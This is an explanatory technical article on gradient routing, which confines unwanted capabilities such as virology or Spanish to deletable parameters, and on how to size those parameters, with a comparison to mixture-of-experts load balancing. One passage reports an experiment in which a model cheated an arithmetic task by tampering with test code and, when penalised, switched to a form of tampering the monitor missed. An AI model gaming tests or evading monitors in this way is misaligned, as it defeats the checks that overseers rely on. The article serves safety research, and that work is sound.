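# How the size of deletable parameters affects where a neural network learns unwanted capabilities

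## Gradient routing and deletable parameters

Gradient routing is a method of training a neural network so that chosen data changes only a chosen part of it. Its main use so far is removing capabilities. For example, researchers let a network learn from text on virology, confine what it learns there to a chosen set of parameters, and delete those parameters after training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*, on models of up to 0.7 billion parameters. By October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) had applied it to a language model of 32 billion parameters in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. It remains a research technique. Anthropic states that none of its production models use it in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes a version the company developed with AE Studio.

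Forget data is the training data for the capability to be removed, and retain data is all the other training data. Deletable parameters are set aside to hold the unwanted capability, while retained parameters stay in the model. Ablation means deleting the deletable parameters, usually by setting them to zero. The number of parameters to set aside is a design choice that may affect how cleanly the capability is removed, how much useful ability is lost with it, and how smoothly the network trains.

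### What the method acts on

A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model uses its parameters to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss measures how poor the prediction was, and is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. After each batch of text, a procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the loss to compute a gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. An optimizer then makes a gradient update, nudging each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Training consists of many such updates.

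Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately through a layer of hidden units. A unit's incoming weights determine when it becomes active, and its outgoing weights what it adds to the MLP's output. Heads and units are convenient for routing because a designer can zero one and still have a working network of the same shape.

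### The masked backward pass

Ordinary backpropagation applies the chain rule: the gradient at any point in the calculation is a sum over the later quantities computed directly from it. Cloud and colleagues multiply each term of that sum by a weight that depends on the training example:

$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z_i)}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u \in \text{child}(v)} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)} \, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z_i)}{\tilde{\partial} u} \, \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

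Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th example, $L$ the loss, $v$ a quantity in the network, and $\text{child}(v)$ the set of quantities computed directly from $v$. The tilde marks a routed derivative. If every $\alpha$ equals 1, this is standard backpropagation. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection for that example. Routing does not change the forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction.

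In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, the core of it fits on one line:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

`act` is the output of a layer, and `detach()` returns the same values as constants, through which no gradient flows. The gradient therefore flows back through `act` only where the mask is 1. Since `x` equals `act` whether the mask is 0 or 1, the mask doesn't change the prediction.

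This line masks activations, which has two side effects. Blocking the gradient at a unit's output also keeps that signal from reaching every earlier layer, and the unit's outgoing weights can still update. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore compute all the gradients normally and zero those of the retained parameters just before the optimizer updates the weights. In terms of the rule above, they set $\alpha$ to 0 only on the connections that lead back to those parameters themselves.

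### One forget example, one retain example

In the talk *Gradient Routing*, Turner (2024) gave the example that when a network trains on a token like "forest", only the weights meant to hold knowledge of trees may change. Suppose a network is trained with Shilov and colleagues' procedure on the labelled forget example "The fox ran into the forest". The whole network, including the deletable parameters, makes the prediction and gives "forest" a probability of, say, 0.02, for a loss of about 3.9. Backpropagation computes gradients for every parameter, the mask zeroes those of the retained parameters, and the optimizer updates only the deletable ones. The network then predicts "forest" slightly better, and all of the improvement is in the parameters that will be deleted.

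The next example, "She ate the apple", is labelled as retain data. This time the deletable parameters are set to zero during the forward pass, so the network has to work without them, as it will after ablation. Only the retained parameters update. On a third kind of data, without confident labels, the network trains normally and all parameters update. When training ends, the researchers permanently set the deletable parameters to zero.

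Other versions of gradient routing restrict updates less. Cloud and colleagues let retain data update every parameter, then trained briefly on retain data after ablation to repair the damage. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) let some batches of forget data update the shared parameters, half of them in their main experiment.

### Why not just filter the data?

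Anyone who can label forget data well enough to route it could instead filter it out of the training data. With perfect labels, filtering is hard to beat because a network cannot learn from text it was not trained on, and Cloud and colleagues treat filtering as the gold standard.

The labels contain errors. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data, and some hazardous documents still got through. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during training, describes how both kinds of error do harm, since the model still learns the capability from missed documents and useful text is lost when harmless documents are flagged. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models can also learn a capability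 from short passages in otherwise benign documents, so a filter that labels whole documents has to discard a lot of good text to remove those passages.

Filtering has no effect on the forget data it misses. Gradient routing might still confine what the network learns from that data to the deletable parameters, if learning from labelled examples there leads the network to use the same parameters for unlabelled ones. This possibility is the main argument for the method.

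A related argument comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Ward and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic task that it could cheat at by tampering with the test code, and used a monitor that detected only one form of tampering. When they penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped using that form and switched to an undetected one on about 26% of attempts. When they instead routed flagged attempts to deletable parameters and left the reward unchanged, cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero once they deleted those parameters.

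Cloud and colleagues also argue that entanglement makes filtering difficult. General biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, so a narrow filter may remove too little and a broad one would ruin the model for biologists. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) partly supports this, reporting that filtering has worked for entire scientific domains but failed for some niche topics. Its effect on closely related skills, such as offensive and defensive hacking, is an open question. But entanglement is a problem for routing too. Cloud and colleagues concede that removing a capability may necessarily harm others that depend on it, and claim only that routing could plausibly make this trade-off more efficient.

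### The absorption hypothesis

Why should unlabelled forget data end up in the deletable parameters when no mask sends it there? Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation in three steps, which they call absorption:

1. Routing a limited set of data to a region creates features there that are relevant to a broader task.
2. Those features then take part in predictions on related data that nobody routed, and reduce the errors on it.
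3. Because the errors are already small, the network does not learn the same features elsewhere.

For a language model, the gradient on the score of the correct token has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. If the deletable units have already raised the probability of "forest" from 0.02 to 0.90, the gradient at that word in an unlabelled story has size 0.10 instead of 0.98, and the retained parameters have much less to learn from. This works only if the deletable units are active when the model trains on the unlabelled story.

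Absorption is a hypothesis, and researchers define the term differently. Ward and colleagues call the shrinking of the error "inoculation" and use "absorption" for a different effect, in which a smaller share of each update goes to the retained parameters. They describe their evidence for this second effect as weak. Roland and colleagues use absorption to explain their results, but say that it has not yet been investigated directly.

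### Measuring the result

The undiscovered rate is the fraction of forget data that the labeller missed and that the network therefore trains on without the forget mask. Leakage measures how much the model learned from that data in spite of the routing. To compute it, Shilov and colleagues train a series of ordinary models on the same retain data plus growing amounts of forget data, and find the amount that gives the same forget loss as the routed model after ablation:

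$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{forget tokens giving an ordinary model the same forget loss}}{\text{undiscovered forget tokens}}$$

In one run, the network trained on 144 million undiscovered tokens of Spanish but was no better at Spanish than an ordinary model trained on 965,000, so leakage was about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. Because leakage is calculated from the forget loss, a model will also have low leakage if ablation has damaged its overall performance, so leakage figures mean little without the retain loss.

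Such damage can be a sign of over-absorption, in which general abilities end up in the deletable parameters. In Cloud and colleagues' largest model, ablation raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 it added on the hazardous biology targeted for removal. Brief further training on web text repaired most of the damage. This suggests that the rest of the network had partly just adapted to having the deleted units, which is a less serious problem than losing the abilities themselves.

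Losses are awkward to compare, because going from 3 to 2 takes far more computation than going from 10 to 9. Roland and colleagues convert them into a compute ratio. They train a baseline on all the data, fit a curve $L(s)$ of its loss against training step $s$, and read off when the baseline reached the loss $\ell$ of the model under study:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

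If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and matched the model by step 6,000, the ratio is 0.60. A good result is a ratio near 1 on retain data and a low one on forget data. The forget ratio will not be zero even after perfect filtering, since general English helps with any topic. On a collection of children's stories, a filtered model scored 0.65 on a category it had never trained on. The clearest numerical evidence for routing also comes from this metric. With half the labels missing, Roland and colleagues measured a forget ratio of 0.85 for filtering and 0.60 for routing.

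The compute penalty is one minus that fraction, so a fraction of 0.95 is a penalty of 5%. For a model with its biology routed out, Shilov and colleagues report a penalty on general knowledge of 5% in one place and 6% in another. Filtering had penalties of −10% and −15% on the same measure, because the filtered models used the freed computation to learn other subjects. The two groups' figures are not quite interchangeable, since Shilov and colleagues fit their curve across models of four sizes and Roland and colleagues fit theirs within a single run.

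### The question of size

Suppose the deletable part is far too small, such as a single hidden unit. If the masks are strict and the labels are perfect, the network fails to learn most of the forget data, and none of it leaks into the retained parameters. But if the labeller misses some stories, one unit can do little to reduce the error on them, so their gradients stay large and the retained parameters learn from them. On this reasoning, too little deletable capacity leaves knowledge in the retained parameters mainly through missed labels and loose masks.

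If the deletable part is half the network, a good deal of general ability may end up in parameters that will be deleted, because unlabelled data updates every parameter and most of that data is harmless. Ward and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason their routed models often did worse than competing models at the intended task. A very large or very small deletable part might also disturb training, because the retained parameters have to work both with and without the deletable ones.

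These arguments are theoretical, and few experiments vary only the size of the deletable parameters. Shilov and colleagues found that leakage fell as their models grew, but they kept the number of deletable units and heads per block fixed, so the deletable fraction shrank as the model and its training data grew. The location of the deletable parameters also matters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports that when hazardous knowledge is moved into removable modules of an already trained model, some of it stays in components the procedure never updates, including attention, so deleting the modules does not remove it.

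Cloud and colleagues report that their results are sensitive to the choice of region, among other settings. The accompanying forum post, also titled *Gradient Routing*, lists "how much of the network to route to" as another thing that needs tuning. Researchers developing gradient routing also suspect that ideas from existing methods, including mixture-of-experts models, will improve it. These models divide the data among many parallel sub-networks.

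## Choosing which parameters to make deletable and counting them

Gradient routing requires choosing the deletable parameters before training starts. Cloud and colleagues compare this to choosing a network's architecture, where designers start from intuition, run small experiments and keep what works on the problem at hand. Their checklist includes whether the chosen region has enough capacity to learn the task routed to it and what proportion of the training data is routed there, but they offer no formula connecting the two.

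The three designs below all train a model from scratch, but they differ in where they put the deletable parameters and which data can update them. Raw parameter counts are therefore not enough to compare their sizes.

### New neurons in some layers

Cloud and colleagues call their design Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it mainly on a model of 28 million parameters and eight layers, which they trained on children's stories. Any story that mentioned a tree, a forest or a woodland was forget data. The procedure has three steps:

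1. Expand: add 64 new MLP neurons (hidden units), with random starting weights, to each of the first five layers.
2. Route: train the whole model from scratch. Retain stories update everything, including the new neurons. On selected tokens in forget stories, the new neurons update in full, while masks shrink or reverse the updates to the original neurons in those five layers.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then run the brief repair training on 64 retain stories, usually for two update steps or fewer.

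The more typical a word is of the forget stories, the stronger its mask. "Tree" occurs about 100 times per 10,000 tokens in forget stories and never in retain stories, so it gets the strongest mask, an $\alpha$ of −0.75 at the original neurons. "Bird" is about four times as common in forget stories as in retain stories, and its $\alpha$ is about 0.27, so the original neurons still learn from it, but slowly. "Room" has an $\alpha$ of 1, so it is not routed.

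A negative $\alpha$ pushes the original neurons towards worse predictions. Cloud and colleagues speculate that this starts a "tug of war", in which the original neurons lower the score of a routed word while the new neurons raise it. If so, the 64 new neurons may use some of their capacity to cancel the original neurons' effect, leaving less for learning about trees.

Cloud and colleagues made MLP neurons deletable, citing evidence that transformers store factual information in their MLPs. They also tried attention heads, but found that deleting those greatly harmed performance on retain data. The last three layers of the model have no masks, so they learn from forget stories in the ordinary way.

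For their 0.7-billion-parameter model, the same researchers designated 80 MLP dimensions as deletable in each of the first eight of 20 layers. They routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and set $\alpha$ for the other neurons in those layers to −0.00000005, which is effectively zero.

### A slice of every layer

Shilov and colleagues call their version Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which is the procedure in the earlier example of the fox and the apple. They reserve part of the model's normal width rather than enlarging the model: 64 MLP units and one attention head in every transformer block. The deletable parameters are the incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights of those units, and the weights that carry information into and out of the reserved head. By default, the retained parameters are everything else, including the embedding table, which stores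 a vector for each token in the vocabulary.

The table below recaps how SGTM treats each class of training data. It also gives the split in the main experiments, where the researchers removed Spanish from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia.

| Class | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters updated | Bilingual stories, perfect labels | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
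| Labelled forget data | All | Deletable | All Spanish | Articles labelled as biology |
| Labelled retain data | Retained | Retained | 25% of English | 10% of other articles |
| Unlabelled data | All | All | 75% of English | 90% of other articles |

Shilov and colleagues move part of the Spanish text into the unlabelled class to imitate a labeller that misses some of it. They make an exception for the embedding table in the bilingual experiment and let both languages update it, because Spanish uses many tokens that never occur in the English stories.

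The deletable parameters train on much more than forget data. With perfect labels, they update on all 718 million Spanish tokens and three quarters of the 466 million English tokens, or about 90% of the total. The rest of each transformer block updates only on the English tokens, which are 39% of the total. In the Wikipedia experiment, the deletable parameters also update on about 90% of the tokens, but biology makes up only 3.7%, so a large majority of the tokens they train on have no biology label.

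Reserving an attention head goes against Cloud and colleagues' experience with heads. When Shilov and colleagues left attention shared, the balance between removing biology and keeping everything else got worse. But they also shared the outgoing MLP weights in that variant, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the head.

### Small modules beside a shared core

Roland and colleagues wanted a single model with several capabilities that an operator could switch off one at a time. Their design is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer has a large core MLP that is always active, and next to it one small MLP for each domain. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever are switched on:

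$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the vector entering the layer, $E_1$ is the core MLP and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if $E_i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $m_1$ is always 1. All domains share the attention and embeddings, which update together with the core MLP. To remove virology, the operator sets the virology module's $m_i$ to 0 in every layer.

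Every batch of training text comes from a single dataset, either the general one or one of the domains. Three settings control the batches. The values here are from the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp:

- The auxiliary factor is how often a domain's batches occur, relative to its natural share of the data. It was 4 for Lisp and 3 for the other domains, with fewer general batches to compensate.
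- The auxiliary spread is the probability that a domain batch updates the shared parameters as well as its own module. It was 0.5. Raising it helps the model learn the domain, but leaves more of the domain behind after ablation.
- Core robustness is the probability that a general batch also switches on one random module, which then updates too. It was 0.2. The purpose is to make the core perform equally well with a module on or off.

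With these settings, the virology module updates on roughly six times as much general text as virology text. Virology is 0.25% of the training tokens, and the auxiliary factor of 3 raises its share of batches to about 0.75%. General text makes up nearly 97% of batches. A fifth of those switch on a module, and a quarter of the time it is the virology module, so general text switches on the virology module in about 4.8% of all batches.

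In the abstract of their conference paper, Roland and colleagues called GRAM a gradient-routed mixture of experts. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model uses a learned router to pick which sub-networks process each token, but in GRAM, which has no router, the batch's label determines this.

### A worked count

Shilov and colleagues list their models' dimensions, which lets us calculate how many parameters "64 units and one head" contain in the bilingual model. That model has 12 layers and a width of 512, so a vector of 512 numbers represents each token as it passes from block to block. Each MLP has 2,048 hidden units. The 32 attention heads in each layer divide the width equally, so each handles 16 dimensions.

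A hidden unit needs 512 incoming weights, one bias and 512 outgoing weights. An attention head computes three vectors for each token, known as the query, key and value. Each of them needs a matrix of 512 by 16, and a further matrix of 16 by 512 carries the result back to the full width. The deletable parameters in one layer are therefore:

$$\underbrace{512 \times 64 + 64 + 64 \times 512}_{\text{64 MLP units: } 65{,}600} \; + \; \underbrace{3 \times 512 \times 16 + 16 \times 512}_{\text{one head: } 32{,}768} \; = \; 98{,}368$$

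The twelve layers have 1,180,416 deletable parameters in total. The whole model has 63.9 million parameters, so the capacity share is 1.85%. But 25.7 million of those are in the embedding table, which holds 512 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens. The share of the transformer blocks alone is 3.1%, or about one part in 32, because each layer reserves 64 of its 2,048 units and one of its 32 heads.

Spanish made up about 61% of the tokens but half of the stories, since each Spanish story is a translation of an English one. The token share is higher because the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, came from a mostly English model and breaks Spanish into more pieces.

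The Wikipedia model has 254 million parameters, 16 layers, a width of 1,024 and 4,096 units per MLP. The 64 deletable units and one deletable head in each layer have 262,208 parameters. Across all layers, that makes 4.20 million, or 1.65% of the model's parameters and 2.1% of those in its blocks. The head accounts for half of the deletable parameters, up from a third in the bilingual model, because a head's parameter count grows with the square of the width when the number of heads stays at 32, while a unit's grows only in proportion to the width.

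### Three measures of size

The size of the deletable part can be measured in three ways. The most obvious is capacity share, the fraction of the model's parameters that are deletable, which means little unless the denominator is stated. The second is the number of deletable parameters active on each token, which determines how much computation the deletable part adds. The third compares capacity share with data share, the fraction of the training data that covers the unwanted subject, because a region large enough for a rare subject may be too small for a common one.

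In the table below, each GRAM capacity share is for one module, relative to a model with only that module switched on. The last column is capacity share divided by data share.

| Design and model | Deletable part | Parameters | Capacity share | Data share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand-Route-Ablate, 28M (Cloud and colleagues) | 64 MLP neurons in five of eight layers | 0.33M | 1.2% | 20% | 0.06 |
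| Virology model, 0.7B (Cloud and colleagues) | 80 MLP dimensions in layers 0 to 7 of 20 | 2.0M | 0.28% | Not reported | – |
| SGTM, 64M (Shilov and colleagues) | 64 of 2,048 MLP units and 1 of 32 heads in all 12 layers | 1.18M | 1.85% | 61% | 0.03 |
| SGTM, 254M (Shilov and colleagues) | 64 of 4,096 MLP units and 1 of 32 heads in all 16 layers | 4.20M | 1.65% | 3.7% | 0.45 |
| GRAM, 26M (Roland and colleagues) | Four modules of width 192 beside a core of 1,856 | 1.6M each | 6% | About 2% each, if topics are equal in size | About 3 |
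| GRAM, 800M (Roland and colleagues) | Four modules of width 640 beside a core of 6,400 | 49.2M each | 5.8% | 0.25% each | 23 |

The capacity shares are all under 7%, but they differ greatly relative to the amount of data. The ratio of capacity to data for the 800-million-parameter GRAM model is more than 700 times the ratio for the bilingual SGTM model. Counting the oversampled batches lowers GRAM's ratio to about 8, which is still around 250 times SGTM's. The bilingual model had about 600 Spanish tokens for every deletable parameter, while each GRAM module had more parameters than its domain had tokens.

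The rows also differ in their masks and subjects, so this table can't show which ratio is best. The denominators aren't all counted the same way either. The 28 million parameters of the Expand-Route-Ablate model cannot include its embedding table, because that table alone would have 25.7 million. Including it would lower the capacity share to about 0.6%.

The deletable share of the stored model can also differ from the deletable share of the active model. In one series of experiments on the children's stories, Roland and colleagues raised the number of GRAM modules from four to 20. At most one module was active at a time, so the computation per token stayed the same and a single module remained 6% of the active model. With 20 modules, though, the model had about 31 million deletable parameters and about 24 million shared ones, so more than half of the stored model was deletable.

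Active parameters matter for a fair comparison too. An extra active module takes computation, and Roland and colleagues shorten training to keep the total equal to that of an ordinary model. They multiply the planned number of training tokens by

$$\lambda = \frac{L_{\text{base}} P_{\text{base}}}{L_{\text{core}} P_{\text{core}} + L_{\text{aux}} (P_{\text{core}} + P_{\text{aux}})}$$

where each $P$ is a number of parameters and each $L$ a number of tokens. The subscripts stand for the ordinary model, for general batches and the shared parameters, and for domain batches and one module. At 800 million parameters the correction is a fraction of a percent, because domain batches are rare. With larger modules or more domain data it would grow, and an experiment on module size under this rule would change the length of training as well.

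Whether the deletable part grows or shrinks as models get larger depends on how it is measured. The models that Shilov and colleagues used to measure leakage all have 64 deletable units and one deletable head per block. The deletable part falls from about 9% of the transformer blocks at 8 million parameters to 3.1% at 64 million. As a share of the whole model, it rises from 1.4% to 1.85%, because the embedding table takes up 83% of the smallest model and only 40% of the largest. The absolute number of deletable parameters increases more than tenfold. The lower leakage in larger models therefore coincides with a smaller deletable part as a share of the blocks, but a larger one as a share of the whole model or in absolute number.

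GRAM's scaling experiments also don't hold module size constant by every measure. Roland and colleagues kept each module at about 10% of the core MLP's width as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but a module's size relative to the whole model rose from about 1.2% to 6.6%.

### Does the kind of parameter matter?

Two deletable regions with equal parameter counts may still differ in what they can learn. Roland and colleagues tested this on 100-million-parameter models by building the modules either as small MLPs, GRAM's usual design, or as low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are pairs of thin matrices whose product adjusts an existing weight matrix. In the 800-million-parameter model, a rank-128 adapter on both matrices of an MLP has about as many parameters as a GRAM module with 640 hidden units. But the adapter can only modify what existing hidden units do, whereas the GRAM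 module adds new ones.

They trained both kinds of module, MLPs and adapters, with GRAM's procedure and with a second method. In the second method, the model first learns from general data alone, and then the module is fitted with the rest of the model frozen. MLPs and adapters trained by the same method gave similar results for general ability, domain ability and removal, while the difference between the two methods was larger.

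This suggests that the module's form is a secondary choice, at least among modules attached to MLPs. Every module in the comparison had 10% of the core MLP's parameters, so the comparison doesn't test whether 10% is a good size.

### Why these sizes?

Cloud and colleagues give no reason for choosing 64 neurons or 80 dimensions. Shilov and colleagues say they chose the size for the bilingual model to approximate a realistic case, in which a developer would set aside only a small part of the weights for unwanted knowledge. That is sensible for a rare subject such as virology, but the unwanted subject made up most of the training data in their experiment. The Wikipedia model is closer to the realistic case because the unwanted subject made up only around 4% of its data, although they note that even this is probably more than a developer would meet in practice. They used 64 units and one head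 again for that model and did not explain the choice separately.

Two further Wikipedia runs used 128 and 256 units to explore whether the model could be good at biology before ablation and poor at it afterwards. Both runs also used looser masks, which let forget data update some of the shared weights, and the 256-unit run used a larger share of labelled retain data. Any difference from the 64-unit model could therefore come from these changes rather than from the number of units.

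In the 26-million-parameter GRAM model, a core of width 1,856 and one module of width 192 add up to 2,048, the MLP width of the ordinary model in the comparison, so both models have the same number of active parameters. This only partly explains the widths, because a core of 1,984 with modules of 64 would give the same total. For the larger models, Roland and colleagues kept the core at full width and added modules of about 10%, but they don't explain why they chose that figure.

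They abandoned it in one experiment, where they removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. They cut each module from about 10% of the ordinary MLP's size to 1.25%, or roughly 60 hidden units, and the core to 95%, and they report that this was necessary for good performance. This is the only case in these three designs where the researchers say a size had to change, and it suggests that smaller modules work better when labels are scarce.

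It is less clear why the change helped. Unlabelled batches switch on the core and all four modules. At the original sizes, this would have made the active MLP 40% larger than the ordinary model's, but at the new sizes the two are equal. The smaller modules may have learned less general knowledge from the unlabelled text, or the change may have helped mainly by keeping the computation per token close to the ordinary model's. Roland and colleagues changed the core and the modules together and published no results for the original sizes with half the labels missing, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

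## What mixture-of-experts training shows about competition between modules

Researchers have trained mixture-of-experts models, whose modules compete for data, since 1991, long before the first gradient routing experiments in 2024. In modern versions, a learned router picks which sub-networks, or experts, process each token. Without controls, the router often sends nearly all tokens to a few experts. This resembles absorption, in which deletable parameters that have learned from labelled forget data also take over the learning from unlabelled forget data. The comparison helps show what absorption depends on, although most methods of controlling a router are unsuitable for gradient routing.

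### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

In a transformer, the experts usually replace the MLP, and each expert is itself an MLP. The attention layers stay shared. When a token arrives as a vector $x$, the router multiplies it by a learned vector $w_i$ for each of the $N$ experts and turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(w_j \cdot x)}$$

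Only the $K$ experts with the highest probabilities run. The layer adds up their outputs, weighting each by its probability:

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } K} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Using only some of the experts for each token reduces the compute needed to run a large model. The survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, as having 671 billion parameters but using only 37 billion for each token. Its router picks eight of 256 experts, and the model always uses one more.

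A token trains only the experts that processed it. The other experts had no effect on the prediction, so their gradient is zero. How much an expert learns therefore depends on how often the router picks it.

### How a few experts take over

Expert collapse starts by chance, because random starting weights cause some experts to receive more data than others in the first batches (Kossmann, Jia and Aiken, 2022, *Optimizing Mixture of Experts Using Dynamic Recompilations*). Those experts train more and make better predictions. The router learns from the same loss, so it sends them still more data, and they improve further. Eventually a handful of experts, often only the $K$ that each token requires, may process all the data while the others stay nearly untrained.

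The same feedback can be useful. Suppose one expert gains a small lead on legal text and another on medical text. The router then sends more legal text to the first and more medical text to the second, and each improves at its own subject. Kossmann and colleagues hypothesized that this is why the router's assignments settle early in training.

Theorists have proved more about specialisation than about collapse. In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied an artificial classification task whose examples fall into clusters. Each example contains a signal from its own cluster and an equally strong but misleading signal from another. They proved that a single expert of the type they studied cannot exceed 87.5% accuracy, whereas a mixture of such experts trained by gradient descent reaches nearly 100%. Each expert in the mixture specialises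 in at least one cluster, and its random starting weights determine which.

The proof requires the training procedure to rescale every expert's update to the same length, so an expert with more data does not take larger steps. This removes part of the advantage that drives collapse. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can divide the work between experts, but not how often it would fail to do so without the rescaling.

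*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (Candocia, Varma and Davenport, 2026) proves a related result for simpler experts, each of which is a linear function. If the data come from $m$ well-separated clusters of similar size, training succeeds with high probability when the model starts with at least about $m \log m$ experts. The proof also assumes that the experts start close to good solutions, although random starting points worked nearly as well in experiments. The extra experts are necessary because each cluster needs at least one expert that starts near it, and the starting positions are random. In experiments with many clusters and only as many experts as clusters, training mostly failed.

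Gradient routing uses masks to assign the forget data to chosen parameters from the first labelled example, rather than leaving the assignment to chance. It therefore does not need spare modules to make it more likely that one of them learns the subject.

### Balancing the loads

The usual defence against collapse is a second loss that penalises uneven use of the experts:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, P_i$$

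Here $f_i$ is the fraction of routed tokens in a batch that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. Developers multiply this loss by a small weight and add it to the ordinary prediction loss.

Take a layer of four experts with loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and suppose that the average probabilities equal the loads. The loss is

$$4 \times (0.7^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2) = 4 \times 0.52 = 2.08$$

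With even loads of 0.25, the loss would be $4 \times 4 \times 0.0625 = 1$, the minimum. Candocia and colleagues point out that, when loads and probabilities match, this loss equals the number of experts divided by the effective number in use, $1/\sum_i P_i^2$. In the example, the effective number is $1/0.52$, or 1.92, so the four-expert layer works as though it had about two experts.

The fraction $f_i$ is a count, so no gradient flows through it, and the router learns from this loss only through $P_i$. The gradient with respect to $P_i$ is $N f_i$, which is 2.8 for the busy expert and 0.4 for each of the others. The optimizer can reduce the loss by moving probability from the busy expert to the others. It does so even if the busy expert was the best choice for those tokens, because this loss doesn't depend on how well an expert predicts.

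Researchers at DeepSeek proposed a way to balance loads without this extra loss. Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, describe the procedure and report that DeepSeek used it to train both its V3 and V4 models:

1. Give each expert a bias $b_i$, which starts at 0.
2. For each token, pick the $K$ experts with the highest values of $p_i + b_i$.
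3. Update the network on the prediction loss, treating the biases as constants.
4. After each batch, lower the bias of every overloaded expert by a small amount $u$, such as 0.001, and raise the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount.

Suppose the router assigns a token a probability of 0.40 for a busy expert and 0.38 for an idle one. If those probabilities stay fixed, each batch narrows the gap between the adjusted scores by 0.002. The adjusted scores are equal after ten batches, and the token then moves to the idle expert.

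Han and Zhong proved that, in a simplified setting where the router's probabilities never change, tokens move only from overloaded experts to underloaded ones, and loads stay approximately even once they have become so. They also proved that, when the probabilities vary randomly from batch to batch, the total shortfall compared with the best fixed biases grows only logarithmically with training time for certain step sizes. These theorems do not cover what each expert learns from the tokens it receives.

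### Can balancing hinder specialisation?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that it can, though the most direct test is very small. Candocia and colleagues fitted 16 linear experts to synthetic data from six equally common clusters. Without a balancing penalty, the router used an effective 6.09 experts, and every run fitted the data closely. A mild penalty did not harm the fit. Strong penalties spread tokens over more experts, and the success rate fell to between 25% and 45%.

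When the least-used experts were deleted after training, the model trained without a balancing penalty kept its accuracy with only about six experts, while the strongly balanced models needed nearly all 16. Ablating an expert is harmless only if the rest of the model does not rely on it, and balancing makes the model rely on nearly all of its experts.

In large language models, developers often place groups of experts on separate chips and require equal traffic to each group. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, argue that every group then trains on a similar mixture of tokens, so experts in different groups may learn the same things. Encouraging the experts to differ can bring back collapse. They therefore balance traffic between groups while encouraging specialisation within each one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained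 this way had 5.6% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than a comparable model called OLMoE, and its loads were 40% more even. The conflict between balance and specialisation therefore looks manageable.

Teng, Li and Wen (2026) make a different criticism in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, that giving experts equal numbers of tokens does not make them competent. They kept the balancing loss but gave extra weight to tokens on which the chosen experts predicted badly. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, this raised the average score on seven tests from 0.663 to 0.677, and the experts became more specialised by subject. A version balanced with biases instead of the loss scored 0.643, but comparing two ways of balancing cannot show whether balancing itself does harm.

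The largest study, *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026), found that the details of balancing matter little. The researchers trained over 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion parameters and varied both the balancing loss and the biases. The weakest balancing gave the worst results at every scale. Among the other settings, none was clearly best with up to 128 experts. With more experts, the bias method made results worse, perhaps because its steps were too coarse.

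Some balancing therefore helps a model's general quality, and only strong balancing seems to harm it. But Li and colleagues measured how well the whole model predicted text, so their result doesn't settle how balancing affects separation. A model can predict equally well whether one expert holds all its virology knowledge or eight experts each hold a piece, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to delete that knowledge.

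### The capacity factor

Balancing works on averages, and a single batch can still overload an expert. Each expert runs on hardware with limited memory, so many developers also cap the number of tokens it may process per batch. When the router picks one expert per token, Pan and colleagues give the cap as

$$\text{expert capacity} = \frac{T}{N} \times c$$

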